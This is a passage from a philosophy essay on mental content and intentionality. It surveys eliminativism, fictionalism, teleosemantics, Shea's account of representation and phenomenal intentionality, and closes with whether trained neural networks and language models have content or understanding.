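But Wright's solution creates a problem for the denier. Her thesis that there are no facts about content is a claim about content, so it can at best be correct rather than true. We don't usually think that someone who disagrees with us about what is funny has missed a fact. If correct opinions in general have less force than true ones, nobody has to accept the denier's thesis as they would a scientific discovery, however good her arguments are. Wright found no simple contradiction in denying content, and no other argument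 against it that "promises so clean a kill". He mentions the suspicion that if there are no facts about content, there are no facts about anything, but he thinks this is hard to prove.

Boghossian raised another objection, which these replies don't fully answer. Most eliminativists deny that there are beliefs because they think neuroscience gives the real explanation of behaviour. But if the only truth available is deflationary, "This neuron is firing" is true in just the same sense as "That comedian is funny". Eliminativists then can't say that only neuroscience is really true, so they need another way to show that it describes what is really there and folk psychology doesn't.

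### Treating beliefs as a useful fiction

Some philosophers doubt that beliefs exist but want to keep talking about them as a kind of fiction, a view known as mental fictionalism. Adam Toon compares us to children who act as if a doll is crying. When we say that Alice believes the shop is open, we speak as if she had a representation of the shop in her head, but only to pick out a pattern in how she behaves. We might similarly say that an athlete is "on fire", and no discovery about her body temperature would prove us wrong.

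The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the view that talk about beliefs is pretence. The first is that most people don't seem to be pretending when they talk this way. A defence lawyer would not persuade a court by arguing that her client can't have acted on a desire to kill because desires are make-believe. The second is that pretending seems to require a mind that can represent things as other than they are. Toon has tried to explain pretence as a social practice with its own rules, but it is difficult to see how behaviour alone could distinguish someone pretending from someone speaking literally.

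Parent's version avoids both problems. He claims only that eliminativists should treat beliefs as fictional, not that people already do, and his account doesn't mention pretending. He starts from sentences such as "Santa Claus wears a red suit", which we can accept if we take it to mean that Santa wears one according to folklore. To apply this to beliefs, he imagines a long list of the sentences that make up folk psychology. When we have to talk about beliefs, a sentence about them counts as true if a computer could derive it from the list by formal rules. Elsewhere, the eliminativist uses "belief" in its ordinary sense and says that there are no beliefs.

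What Joe Biden thinks about the 2020 election is not part of any folklore. But the list might include the rule that the winner of a contest normally believes he has won. From that rule and the election result, we can derive that Biden believes Trump lost. If the rules don't determine whether a smoker really wants to quit, the fictionalist can add a rule or accept that there is no answer.

Parent admits that his view can look parasitic, since it uses words such as "meaning", which a future science of the mind would have to replace, and once that science arrives we may not need the fiction. He replies that the fiction would still help with Boghossian's objection about neuroscience. GABA is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. "GABA is present at the synapse" is true if GABA is present at the synapse, whereas "Some actions are caused by beliefs" is true, when we need such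 talk, if a computer could derive it from the list. The eliminativist can therefore treat neuroscience differently from folk psychology without using robust truth.

Parent accepts that his eliminativist can't then say that neuroscience, or anything else, is true in the robust sense. This is a lot to give up for someone who began by trusting science to describe reality. The list also doesn't explain why its rules work. Talk about beliefs helps us predict who will come to dinner on Friday, which stories about Santa Claus don't. Something about people must make the rules work, whether a pattern in their behaviour, as Dennett thinks, or states in their brains, as Egan does.

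### What the denier still owes

Each contradiction Boghossian derives depends on a premise that a careful eliminativist can reject, so it remains disputed whether eliminativism is strictly incoherent. But an eliminativist who rejects those premises has to promise another account of what people do when they assert things and argue with one another. That account must distinguish a serious remark from gibberish without relying on the claim that only the remark means something. It must also explain what is wrong with a forecast of sunshine on a day when it rains. A deflationary theory of truth lets the eliminativist call the forecast false, but this only repeats that the day wasn't sunny.

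The denier's account must also cover reasoning. Logicians usually defend a rule of inference by showing that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If no sentence has a truth condition, this can't be a deep explanation of why the rule is good. Parent's list has the same problem, because a computer could apply bad rules to it as easily as good ones. The denier could say that good rules lead to successful predictions, but then she has to explain what makes a string of words a prediction and what makes it successful. Alexander Rosenberg later tried to describe how language could work without truth conditions.

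Whatever account the denier gives of affirming a sentence may apply to machines as well. Parent compares it to a computer storing a string of symbols and making it available for further processing. If that is all affirming involves, a program that uses a sentence in this way affirms it just as a person does.

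## Attempts to explain content in physical terms, 1981–2018

Churchland expected neuroscience to do away with beliefs. Other philosophers, just as committed to a physical account of the mind, thought such an account could include beliefs. They looked for a physical relation between a brain state and horses that would make the state about horses, even when it occurred by mistake and no horse was there.

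### The disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the way one event can indicate another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, an event R indicates a condition C, on his definition, if

P(C | R) = 1

as long as certain background conditions hold. If the doorbells in your neighbourhood ring only when someone presses them, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels pressed them, it would no longer indicate that.

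Suppose you have a brain state that occurs whenever you see a horse. The simplest proposal is that the state is about horses because it indicates them or, more crudely, because horses cause it. But on a dark night a cow causes it too. We want to say you have mistaken a cow for a horse. If the state is about whatever causes it, though, it is about both horses and cows on dark nights, so you have made no mistake. Dretske's definition gives the same result. Since the state can now occur without a horse, it indicates only that there is either a horse or a cow on a dark night.

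Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it). The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat, you haven't mistaken anything for a cat, but the crude theory implies that your thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

From 1986 on, Dretske argued that a state is about what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, even when it is stuck. People give the gauge that function, but Dretske needed functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, so he looked for them in natural selection and learning. Suppose a dog that has been kicked by horses learns to back away whenever a certain brain state occurs. Learning connected that state to backing away because the state indicated horses, so it has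 the function of indicating horses. If a cow later triggers the state, the dog has mistaken the cow for a horse.

Fodor doubted that learning is so free of error. By Dretske's definition, the state indicates horses only if it never occurs without a horse present during the learning, so it would not indicate horses if a cow seen at dusk triggered it even once in that period.

Dretske was more worried about some marine bacteria that do badly in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. If you use a bar magnet to lead them upwards, they die. It looks as though the magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen is. But we could also say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The same problem arises when you look at a chair, because your brain state indicates the light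 from the chair as well as the chair.

Dretske suggested that a state is clearly about the more distant thing if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then there is no fixed list of signals that the state could be about instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. The suggestion also implied that senses an animal is born with could never be wrong. Dretske later stopped treating such learning as necessary for content.

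### Fodor's alternative

Fodor's own solution, which doesn't mention functions, is that your horse state is about horses because the effect of cows on it depends on the effect of horses, and not the reverse. Cows on dark nights set it off only because horses do, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. But if your night vision improved and cows no longer set it off, horses still would.

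One difficulty is that horses set off the state by looking like horses. If that look stopped having any effect, neither horses nor cows would set off the state by sight, which suggests that the state is about the look. Fodor answered that people can also recognise a horse by its whinny, or because someone tells them it is there, so the state doesn't depend on any one look. His answer resembles Dretske's point about learning new ways to detect something, and it doesn't work for an animal that has only one way.

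Another question is why cows' ability to cause the state depends on horses' ability to cause it. The obvious explanation is that the state already means "horse", but the theory is supposed to explain that meaning. Fodor could reply that the dependence is a fact about causes, whatever explains it. But his rule applies to "intact" perceivers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would need some notion of proper function to say who is intact.

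### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws past. As with the toad and the strip of cardboard, whether this is a mistake depends on whether the state that triggers the tongue means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Dretske's later theory belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on functions that come from selection or learning. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two other leading defenders of teleosemantics, disagree about what the frog's state means.

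In 1984 Millikan argued that we should look at what uses the state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger, even if many slaps were false alarms, because diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger. In the frog, the mechanism that catches prey uses the state. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state means that food is there. This account avoids Fodor's complaint about Dretske, since the state need never have been fully reliable.

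But besides food, a successful snap required gravity, oxygen, a fly without a disease and no crow nearby. Millikan excludes gravity and oxygen by saying that a state's content covers only conditions that vary along with the state. The disease and the crow are harder to exclude, because they do vary and they affected whether the frog survived its meal.

Neander looks at what the frog's visual system can respond to. It can't tell whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have favoured frogs for being able to see that. It favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, because such things were often food. On her theory, the state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing". The frog is right about the pellet but can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander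 also argues that the state isn't about light, because the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the thing that reflects it, not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to show an odd consequence of Millikan's theory. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski points out that if you planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

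I think Neander's theory does better here, since it says that the kimu see red. She also argues that it fits how scientists explain vision, which begins with visible features. But Millikan points out that being nutritious is invisible, and asks how a tortoise could ever think that there is food somewhere if its states can be about only what causes them. Neander offers her theory only for perception, so she would need another explanation of such thoughts.

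Fodor thought the frog showed that teleosemantics could not work. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were flies, then evolution favoured snapping at flies exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that two things can always occur together even though only one matters to selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state means, because the fly's appearance and its food value both helped keep frogs alive. Millikan and Neander each add a rule for choosing between the two, but their rules give different answers.

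PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories. Dennett accepts it, and David Papineau does too for animals that lack separate beliefs and desires. The indeterminacy matters little for frogs, but people can want food without caring whether it is small, dark or moving, so a theory of human thought has to distinguish these contents.

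### Sums, rabbits and tomorrow

Functions help with one of Kripke's problems, explaining why forgetting to carry is a mistake. Suppose a child keeps up the habit of carrying because it led to answers that her teacher marked right. Carrying then has the function of producing those answers, so forgetting to carry is a failure, like a heart missing a beat. Kripke's sceptic will say that if she has only added numbers below 57, her habit might equally have the function of quadding. But she got those answers by working through the columns, and nothing in that procedure changes at 57.

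Quine's problem is harder. An animal that catches a rabbit also catches attached rabbit parts, so its history of successful hunts fits both "rabbit" and "rabbit part" as the content of its mental state. In 1996 Fodor made a similar objection about triangles, since every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles. A defender can reply that two properties with exactly the same effects are one property, which people can think of in terms of sides or angles. That reply doesn't solve Quine's problem, because a rabbit and its ear are different things.

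Thinking of one thing in terms of others may also explain how people can think about unicorns, which don't exist and so can't cause thoughts or provide food. The thought of a unicorn might be built from thoughts of horses and horns. Papineau's theory, by contrast, starts from whole desires and beliefs. We desire food if we are in a state that natural selection favoured because it led our ancestors to get food. If that desire and a belief together make us go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire. The theory works less well for a desire that nobody has had before, such as to dance round a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Papineau could say that people build new desires out of old ideas, but then he would have to explain why they don't build the desire for food in the same way. Nobody has yet used any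 of these theories to explain in detail how people think about democracy, quarks or tomorrow.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide in a swamp and, by chance, form an exact copy of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy with them. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in his brain has a function. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires and doesn't see the friends he greets. Under Fodor's rule, which doesn't depend on history, he can have thoughts.

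Nobody should say that Swampman remembers Davidson's childhood. But if he jumps out of the way of a bus, it is hard to believe that nothing in his head represents the bus. Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody made the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Dretske thought we should correct our first reaction to Swampman in the same way.

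Millikan and Neander compare content to water. Before chemists knew what water was, people would have called any liquid that looked and tasted the same "water", and they would have been wrong if it wasn't H₂O. Likewise, if real animals' thoughts have content because of their history, Swampman only seems to have thoughts, however convincing he is.

This comparison works only if there is independent evidence that history matters to thought as H₂O matters to water. Swampman's brain makes him jump exactly as Davidson's would, which suggests that history adds nothing to the explanation of the jump. But biologists do classify things by history; for example, they still count a kidney that no longer filters blood as a kidney.

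Feelings make the Swampman case harder for teleosemantics. If feelings depend only on the present state of the brain, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it is hard to see how he could have it without something seeming red to him. Dretske avoided this problem by holding that consciousness itself depends on content, so Swampman isn't conscious either. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, instead drops the requirement for a history. It argues that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can explain them well as optimised to match the world, just as we can explain a grandmaster's moves by her wish to win. This gives the intuitive answer, but it makes the theory much closer to Dennett's.

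### Shea's two conditions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) combined parts of several of these theories, limiting himself to the representations that scientists attribute to parts of the brain. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) uses Shea's account to argue against aboutness. He quotes Shea setting aside consciousness, justification, the giving of reasons and sentence-like structure.

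On Shea's account, a system must first have a task function, which is an outcome that it brings about robustly (in varied circumstances) and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a review of Shea's book, Calder and Lee give the honeybee dance as an example. Bees dance in a range of situations, and natural selection has stabilised the dance because hives whose bees dance collect more nectar.

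Second, parts inside the system must stand in a relation to the world that helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. The relation may be a correlation, which, unlike Dretske's indication, only has to make something more likely. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among the parts match relations among things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The parts represent whatever the explanatory relation connects them to. The dog's state therefore represents horses, not cows on dark nights, because its correlation with horses explains why backing away saved the dog from kicks.

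Shea accepts that Swampman has no such content when he first appears, but holds that Swampman gains it as survival and learning begin to stabilise his behaviour.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is in particular places. One cell might fire near the entrance to a maze and another at a junction. Suppose the rat has learned to find food in one corner. It reaches that corner from several starting points, so the outcome is robust, and it keeps going there because it found food there before, so learning has stabilised the outcome. Reaching the food is therefore a task function.

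If the rat turns left when the junction cell fires, the cell's correlation with the junction helps explain how the rat reaches the food. On Shea's account, the firing then represents that the rat is at the junction. According to *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, place cells also seem to respond to visual cues, head direction and colour changes, among other things. But if the colour of a wall makes no difference to finding the food, the cell's correlation with that colour doesn't help determine what the cell represents.

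Place cells can also fire while the rat rests somewhere else, in the order of the places along a route. Neuroscientists call this replay. If cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, the links between cells match the layout of the maze. Shea would count this match as representing the layout only if the rat uses it, for example to pick the shorter of two routes.

IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal* describes an experiment by Gupta and colleagues that used a figure-eight maze. The rats' place cells fired in sequences for shortcuts the rats had never taken, so replay can't simply repeat past journeys. Widloski and Foster rearranged the barriers around rats more than 90 times. The replays soon traced new routes to the goal around the barriers, even though the locations where individual cells fired stayed largely the same. The order of firing therefore reflected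 something about the barriers that the individual cells' firing locations did not.

These findings fit Shea's account well, but they don't prove that the rats used the sequences to decide where to go. A stronger test would be to alter a sequence and see whether the rat goes wrong in the way the altered route predicts. The findings also leave open what the cells represent. If the rat always sees the same things in the same places, cells that track its position in a familiar series of sights will guide it to the food just as well as cells that track places.

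Artiga (2026) lists Shea among philosophers who think that using a structural correspondence makes something a clearer case of representation than a mere detector. But Shea also counts correlation, so simple systems can qualify more easily. John Krakauer has objected to positing representations where they don't seem necessary to explain behaviour, and Shea (2022) answers this and other criticisms in a reply to reviewers. Calder and Lee accept that the account is rigorous, but they doubt that it establishes realism by itself, because Shea says too little about why we should infer that content is real from its usefulness in explanations.

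Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, argues that work in this tradition has brought us closer to explaining aboutness. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget disagree, and one of them argues in a reply that explaining what brain scientists mean by representation is one of the "easy" problems. Showing that this kind of representation makes your thought that 2 + 2 = 4 about numbers would, on this view, take a further argument.

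### Functions from training

These theories allow for content in a machine that learns. Rosa Cao compares training a neural network with evolution. An objective function, which scores the network's output, takes the place of biological fitness. Gradient descent, which adjusts the connections little by little to improve the score, takes the place of the process that stabilises behaviour. If training strengthened a connection because it helped the network recognise horses, then helping to recognise horses is that connection's function.

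On these theories, a state has a function if it persisted because of what it did, whatever led someone to set up the process. So a network's functions are not merely borrowed from the engineers who chose its objective, as a fuel gauge's are from its designers. Farmers choose which sheepdogs to breed, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a sense derived from the farmers' purposes.

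The theories disagree about what a network's states would be about. Suppose engineers train a network to pick out photographs of horses, and nearly all the training photographs of horses show them on grass. The network learns to respond to grass as well as horses, and later reports a horse in a picture of an empty field. If we extend Neander's theory to this case, the state behind that report is about the visible pattern that training made the network respond to. That pattern may include the grass, so the report may not be a mistake. On Millikan's theory, the state is about whatever had to be in the picture for the answer to score well, which seems to be a horse but could be anything the people labelling the pictures would call a horse. On Fodor's theory, the answer depends on whether the network responds to grass only because it responds to horses. If it would still respond to grass even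 if horses stopped having any effect on it, the state is about horses or grass.

The theories would disagree about the network even if the engineers had a record of every training photograph and every change to its connections. This differs from the frog's case, where we might blame the disagreement on how little we know about ancestral ponds. More evidence about the network won't settle what its states are about unless we also have a reason to prefer one theory.

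Shea's account can apply to a trained network in the same way as to a rat. Whittington, Muller and colleagues built a model called the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, and after training, some of its units behaved like place cells. If those units help explain how the model succeeds at its task, they represent places for the same reason that the rat's cells do. Resemblance to a brain is not enough, though. *Learning place cell representations and context-dependent remapping* proposes an objective that trains a network to have similar internal activity for nearby places. The trained network has a structural correspondence with space because training rewarded that correspondence, but on Shea's account it would also have to use the correspondence to achieve something in order to represent space.

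A network whose connections matched a trained network's purely by chance would be in Swampman's position. An ordinary copy of a trained network would not, because its connections result from the original's training. Language models are first trained to predict text, so the difficult question is whether their states are about the text or about the things it describes.

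## The view that consciousness is the source of content, 2002 onward

Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Fodor explained a mental state's content by what causes the state or by what the state is for. They disagreed about what a frog's visual state represents when the frog sees a fly, but none of them appealed to what it is like to be the frog. Other philosophers think they went wrong by leaving this out, and that your thought about a fly is about a fly because of what it is like for you to think it.

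Philosophers use "what it is like" to refer to phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. There is something it is like to smell coffee, for example, but presumably not to be a stone. Phenomenal intentionality is the aboutness that a mental state has purely because of how it feels to be in it. Kriegel traces the term to two papers that circulated in the late 1990s, one by Brian Loar and one by Terence Horgan and John Tienson.

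Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject both parts of the common view that sensations feel like something but aren't about anything, while beliefs are about things but don't feel like anything. If you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as the colour of the pen, not as a feature of your own mind. They also say that consciously thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from wondering whether they do, and from thinking about something else.

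The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) separates versions of the view by strength. The weakest claim is that some mental states get their content from conscious experience. Most defenders add that all other content depends at least partly on these states. A few, including David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici, hold that there is no other content.

Horgan and Tienson argue that experience can supply content by imagining a creature whose experiences match yours throughout its life, though it may be only a brain in a vat. You both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Each experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. Either of you might then seem to check with a spirit level, or seem to discover that the picture is a hologram. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the experience alone determines what the world must be like for it to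 be accurate. On this view, Swampman is no puzzle, because if he has Davidson's experiences, he also has many of Davidson's thoughts.

Opponents of Loar, Horgan and Tienson needn't accept the example of the brain in a vat. In *Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003), Wilson criticises all three and thinks that what we say about brains in vats depends on which theory we already hold. Dretske denied that Swampman has any experiences, and he could say the same of a brain that had always been in a vat. Even if experience and content always go together, the content might produce the experience. Brie Gertler raised this objection to a similar argument by Charles Siewert.

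### Beliefs in dreamless sleep

At any moment, you aren't thinking about most of the things you believe. In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, Strawson imagines a man, Louis, who is in dreamless sleep for thirty seconds. We can truly say that Louis believes Mount Fuji is in Australia, but Strawson denies that anything in Louis is about Mount Fuji while he sleeps. His brain is in a state that would lead to certain thoughts if he woke, much as a CD would produce music if someone played it.

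Strawson then imagines a hard disk under your ribs that, once a surgeon connects it, gives you the atomic number of mercury as easily as your memory would. Before it is connected, the information on the disk is plainly not one of your mental states. If a readiness to produce thoughts were enough for content, that information would become a mental state as soon as the surgeon connected the disk, even if you were asleep and felt nothing. Strawson thinks this should worry anyone who says that Louis's sleeping brain contains thoughts about Mount Fuji.

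Other defenders want to keep unconscious beliefs. Searle says that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts and gets its content from them. But suppose a man thinks that women are as capable as men whenever the question comes up, yet treats them as if they weren't. We would naturally say he has an unconscious sexist belief, although he has no disposition to think it consciously. Uriah Kriegel's theory handles this case better. He holds that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational and fully informed interpreter would ascribe to it, and such an interpreter would take the man's behaviour into account. This is close to Dennett's view, except that the content comes from the interpreter's conscious states. But it is strange for a man's unconscious beliefs to depend on someone else's consciousness, especially as the interpreter need not exist.

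Some processes also go on without our noticing, as when someone wakes up with the answer to last night's problem. Jerry Fodor wrote to Strawson in 2002 that most of his thoughts were probably not conscious, so he saw no reason to think that a robot's thought that it was raining must differ from his own. He concluded that robots can have content. Strawson agrees that if unconscious processes have content, robots and pocket calculators can have it too, but he concludes that unconscious processes have none.

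Graham, Horgan and Tienson point out that both sides can agree about how unconscious states work. These states respond to things in the world and guide behaviour, and scientists find it useful to treat them as representations. The two sides disagree about whether this is enough to make the states about something. Brain science is therefore unlikely to refute Strawson, but it gives him no support.

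### What changes when a hearer learns that "dog" is a verb

Horgan and Tienson's best-known example is the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs." Many people first hear it as one word repeated. But "dog" is also a verb meaning to follow, and the sentence has the same grammar as "Cats dogs chase catch mice", which means that cats that dogs chase catch mice. So it means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. If you say it aloud again once you know this, the sounds can be the same, but hearing them is different. Horgan and Tienson argue that the second hearing adds the experience of understanding, and that the meaning is part of that experience.

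They make the same point with "Visiting relatives can be boring", which feels different depending on whether you take it as about guests or trips. They also borrow an example from Strawson, in which two people hear the same speech but only one knows the language.

Rosenberg asks his readers to try the dogs sentence again and reach a different conclusion. He grants that the second hearing is different, but says this is because a new series of mental images, inner words or other items passes through your mind. He considers this only more experience, which gives no reason to think that the experience is about anything. He treats "visiting" the same way. He also accepts that our thoughts seem to have content, but compares this with the way a pain seems to be in your foot. He says we learn to connect the pain with the foot, and its location isn't simply given in the feeling.

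Rosenberg is right that the example doesn't isolate understanding. Someone who has worked out the grammar will tend to pause after the third word, even when reading silently, which changes the imagined sound. But his test can't show that imagery is the only thing that changes. Siewert describes realising in an instant, without any words or pictures, which book a friend means when she asks "Did you bring the book?" Critics who look inward for such experiences report finding less, and nobody has a way to check who is right.

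Mendelovici designed a case to keep the imagery constant. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million sides both look like circles. Suppose someone uses "megagon", the word for the million-sided figure, to mean the thousand-sided one. When she looks at a thousand-sided figure and you look at a million-sided one, you both see something like a circle and think the word "megagon". If the two thoughts feel different, imagery can't explain why. But the two sides dispute whether they do feel different.

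Understanding the dogs sentence also can't consist in a difference in imagery. An image of dogs following dogs fits the shorter sentence "Dogs dog dogs" just as well. A hearer who has understood the longer sentence can say which dogs do the following, namely those that other dogs follow, but someone else could have the same image and be unable to say this. Rosenberg can accept that, since he notes that people attribute different contents to the two hearings partly because of what the hearer does afterward.

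The same point is also a problem for Horgan and Tienson. Suppose a hearer gets the grammar wrong and takes the sentence to mean that dogs follow dogs that dogs follow. He might feel just as strongly that he has understood it, but he has misunderstood it. Horgan and Tienson could reply that his experience differs in some subtler way, but the example no longer makes this obvious. The example is good evidence that understanding a sentence usually changes what it is like to hear it. It is much weaker evidence that this experience gives the sentence its meaning for the hearer, and no evidence for Rosenberg's view that the hearer's thought has no content.

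Wilson reports an experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and had images of a speech on CNN. After doodling and wandering around the room, he had the same thought again with nothing Bush-like in his experience. A defender of the view can allow one content to go with several different experiences, but that doesn't help if there is sometimes no relevant experience. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that if experience determines content, the two have to vary together in the right way, and that nobody has established that they do, especially for thoughts that go beyond perception.

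### Whether experience can settle what Quine left open

Another argument for the view uses Quine's rabbit example. Horgan and Tienson say that you know whether you are thinking about rabbits or about attached rabbit parts, because the two thoughts feel different. If they are right, consciousness settles which of the two you are thinking about, while behaviour, causes and functions seem to leave it open.

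Thinking "rabbit" and thinking "undetached rabbit part" might feel different only because the words sound different in your head. Horgan and Tienson answer that people often think without words. Someone in a workshop may reach for a tool in a cabinet while carrying on a conversation about philosophy without a pause. This is a good example of wordless thought but a poor answer to Quine, because it is far from obvious that the silent thought feels as if it is about the tool rather than its attached parts.

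Kripke had already argued that no sensation could determine that you meant plus and not quus. Defenders of the view can reply that being about addition is part of what the experience of meaning plus is, whereas a headache could accompany any meaning. But unless they can explain how such an experience determines the correct answer to every sum, their position is close to treating meaning as a basic fact.

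The argument also leads to a form of dualism, which many of its supporters may not want. It implies that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still couldn't tell whether we think about rabbits or rabbit parts. If our experience settles the question, the Martian doesn't know what our experience is like, so the physical facts don't determine our experience. A physicalist has to say that the Martian could work out what our experience is like, and so what we are thinking about. But then the physical facts do settle content, and the argument loses one of its premises. Pautz, who also puts consciousness first, objects to the argument for related reasons.

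### How a thought reaches a statue on Easter Island

Strawson describes two people who have exactly the same experience of thinking about a statue. One has seen pictures of a real statue on Easter Island, and those pictures led to her experience. The other has never come across the statue, and a freak event in his brain caused his experience. Only her thought is about the real statue, and Strawson says that this difference is due entirely to what caused the two experiences.

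Horgan and Tienson also think experience isn't enough for reference. Your thoughts about Bill Clinton are about him partly because you stand in the right relations to him. Someone with the same experiences on a duplicate planet would be thinking about the duplicate Clinton. A mind with no body or surroundings would be thinking about nobody, though it would seem to itself to be thinking about someone. In their view, experience settles what a person would have to be like for your thought to be about him, and whether there is such a person depends on the world.

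Causes are still needed to explain which particular thing a thought is about, while experience has to explain how a thought can seem to be about something at all. Rosenberg asks what feature of a feeling could do this. Horgan and Tienson can only repeat that when you see red, you see it as belonging to a thing. That describes seeing accurately but doesn't explain how an experience can present anything beyond itself.

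Defenders of this view disagree about whether aboutness is a relation. Kriegel points out that three attractive claims can't all be true: people can think about Bigfoot, nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist, and thinking about a thing is a relation to it. He rejects the last. On his view, thinking about Bigfoot is a way of being conscious, much as dancing a waltz is a way of moving and not a relation between a dancer and a waltz. Mendelovici and Pitt also deny that aboutness is a relation, whereas David Bourget and Pautz hold that it is a relation to something abstract.

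*Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) is written as a dialogue. One character thinks that Justin Bieber himself is part of his thoughts about Justin Bieber, but has trouble explaining thoughts about Santa Claus, who doesn't exist. The other points out that being taller than someone, or living on the same planet, doesn't bring that person into your mind, and asks why any other relation should. Strawson holds instead that you can't be in an intentional state about something that doesn't exist, though your experience may be the same as if it did.

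### If consciousness is itself an illusion

Some philosophers, including Keith Frankish and Dennett, hold that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. According to Frankish, introspection represents our experiences as having a special felt quality that nothing really has. Strawson calls the denial of experience "the silliest claim that has ever been made in philosophy" and declines to discuss it.

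The view that all content comes from phenomenal consciousness is hard to combine with the view that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. Illusionists say that introspection misrepresents our experiences, but if both views were true, nothing would have content and introspection could not represent anything. Illusionists therefore need another account of content, such as Dennett's. Rosenberg avoids this difficulty because he accepts that we have conscious experiences and denies only that they give our thoughts content.

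### What the view implies for machines

If consciousness is the source of all content, a machine without it has at most derived intentionality, however well it performs. Strawson imagines a robot called Luke that travels round a room, picks out the blue cubes and drops them in a box. In one version engineers program Luke to do this, in another he learns it, and in a third a burst of radiation happens to write the program. Dretske would say that learning makes a difference here, but Strawson says that without experiences, none of these robots has intentionality. He grants that their states have "aboutness", but he uses that word so broadly that it also covers a puddle reflecting Mount Fuji.

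A conscious machine could be in a different position, so whether a language model understands what it writes depends on whether it is conscious. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats that question as open. Good performance won't settle it, even when the task is to report on oneself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents results that may be evidence of what Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, reports and the control of action. But the paper adds that the results do not directly bear on phenomenal consciousness, the kind that matters on this view.

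The answer for machines therefore depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Negro (2023), in *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*, argues that integrated information theory, a leading theory in neuroscience, implies a version of this view of content. The theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, and its supporters think ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Others think consciousness depends on how a system is organised to process information. If they are right, a suitably organised machine could be conscious, and its states could then have content of their own.

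Some recent papers apply similar ideas to language models. Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues that meaning requires conscious experience and that giving a model a body may not be enough. Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might mean nothing by its words. His example is someone who copies hieroglyphs consciously and on purpose, although the signs mean nothing to her. Horgan and Tienson can agree, because the copyist doesn't have the experience of understanding hieroglyphs. But this makes their condition for machines harder to meet, since a machine would need the experience of understanding and not just any experience. A model conscious only of something like a faint hum would not understand Chinese, just as the man in Searle's room does not.

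By contrast, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, hold that language models can understand without experiencing anything, because the structure of meaning is distinct from conscious access to it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It describes functional understanding as the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that models have phenomenal consciousness or the kind of understanding that comes with human experience.

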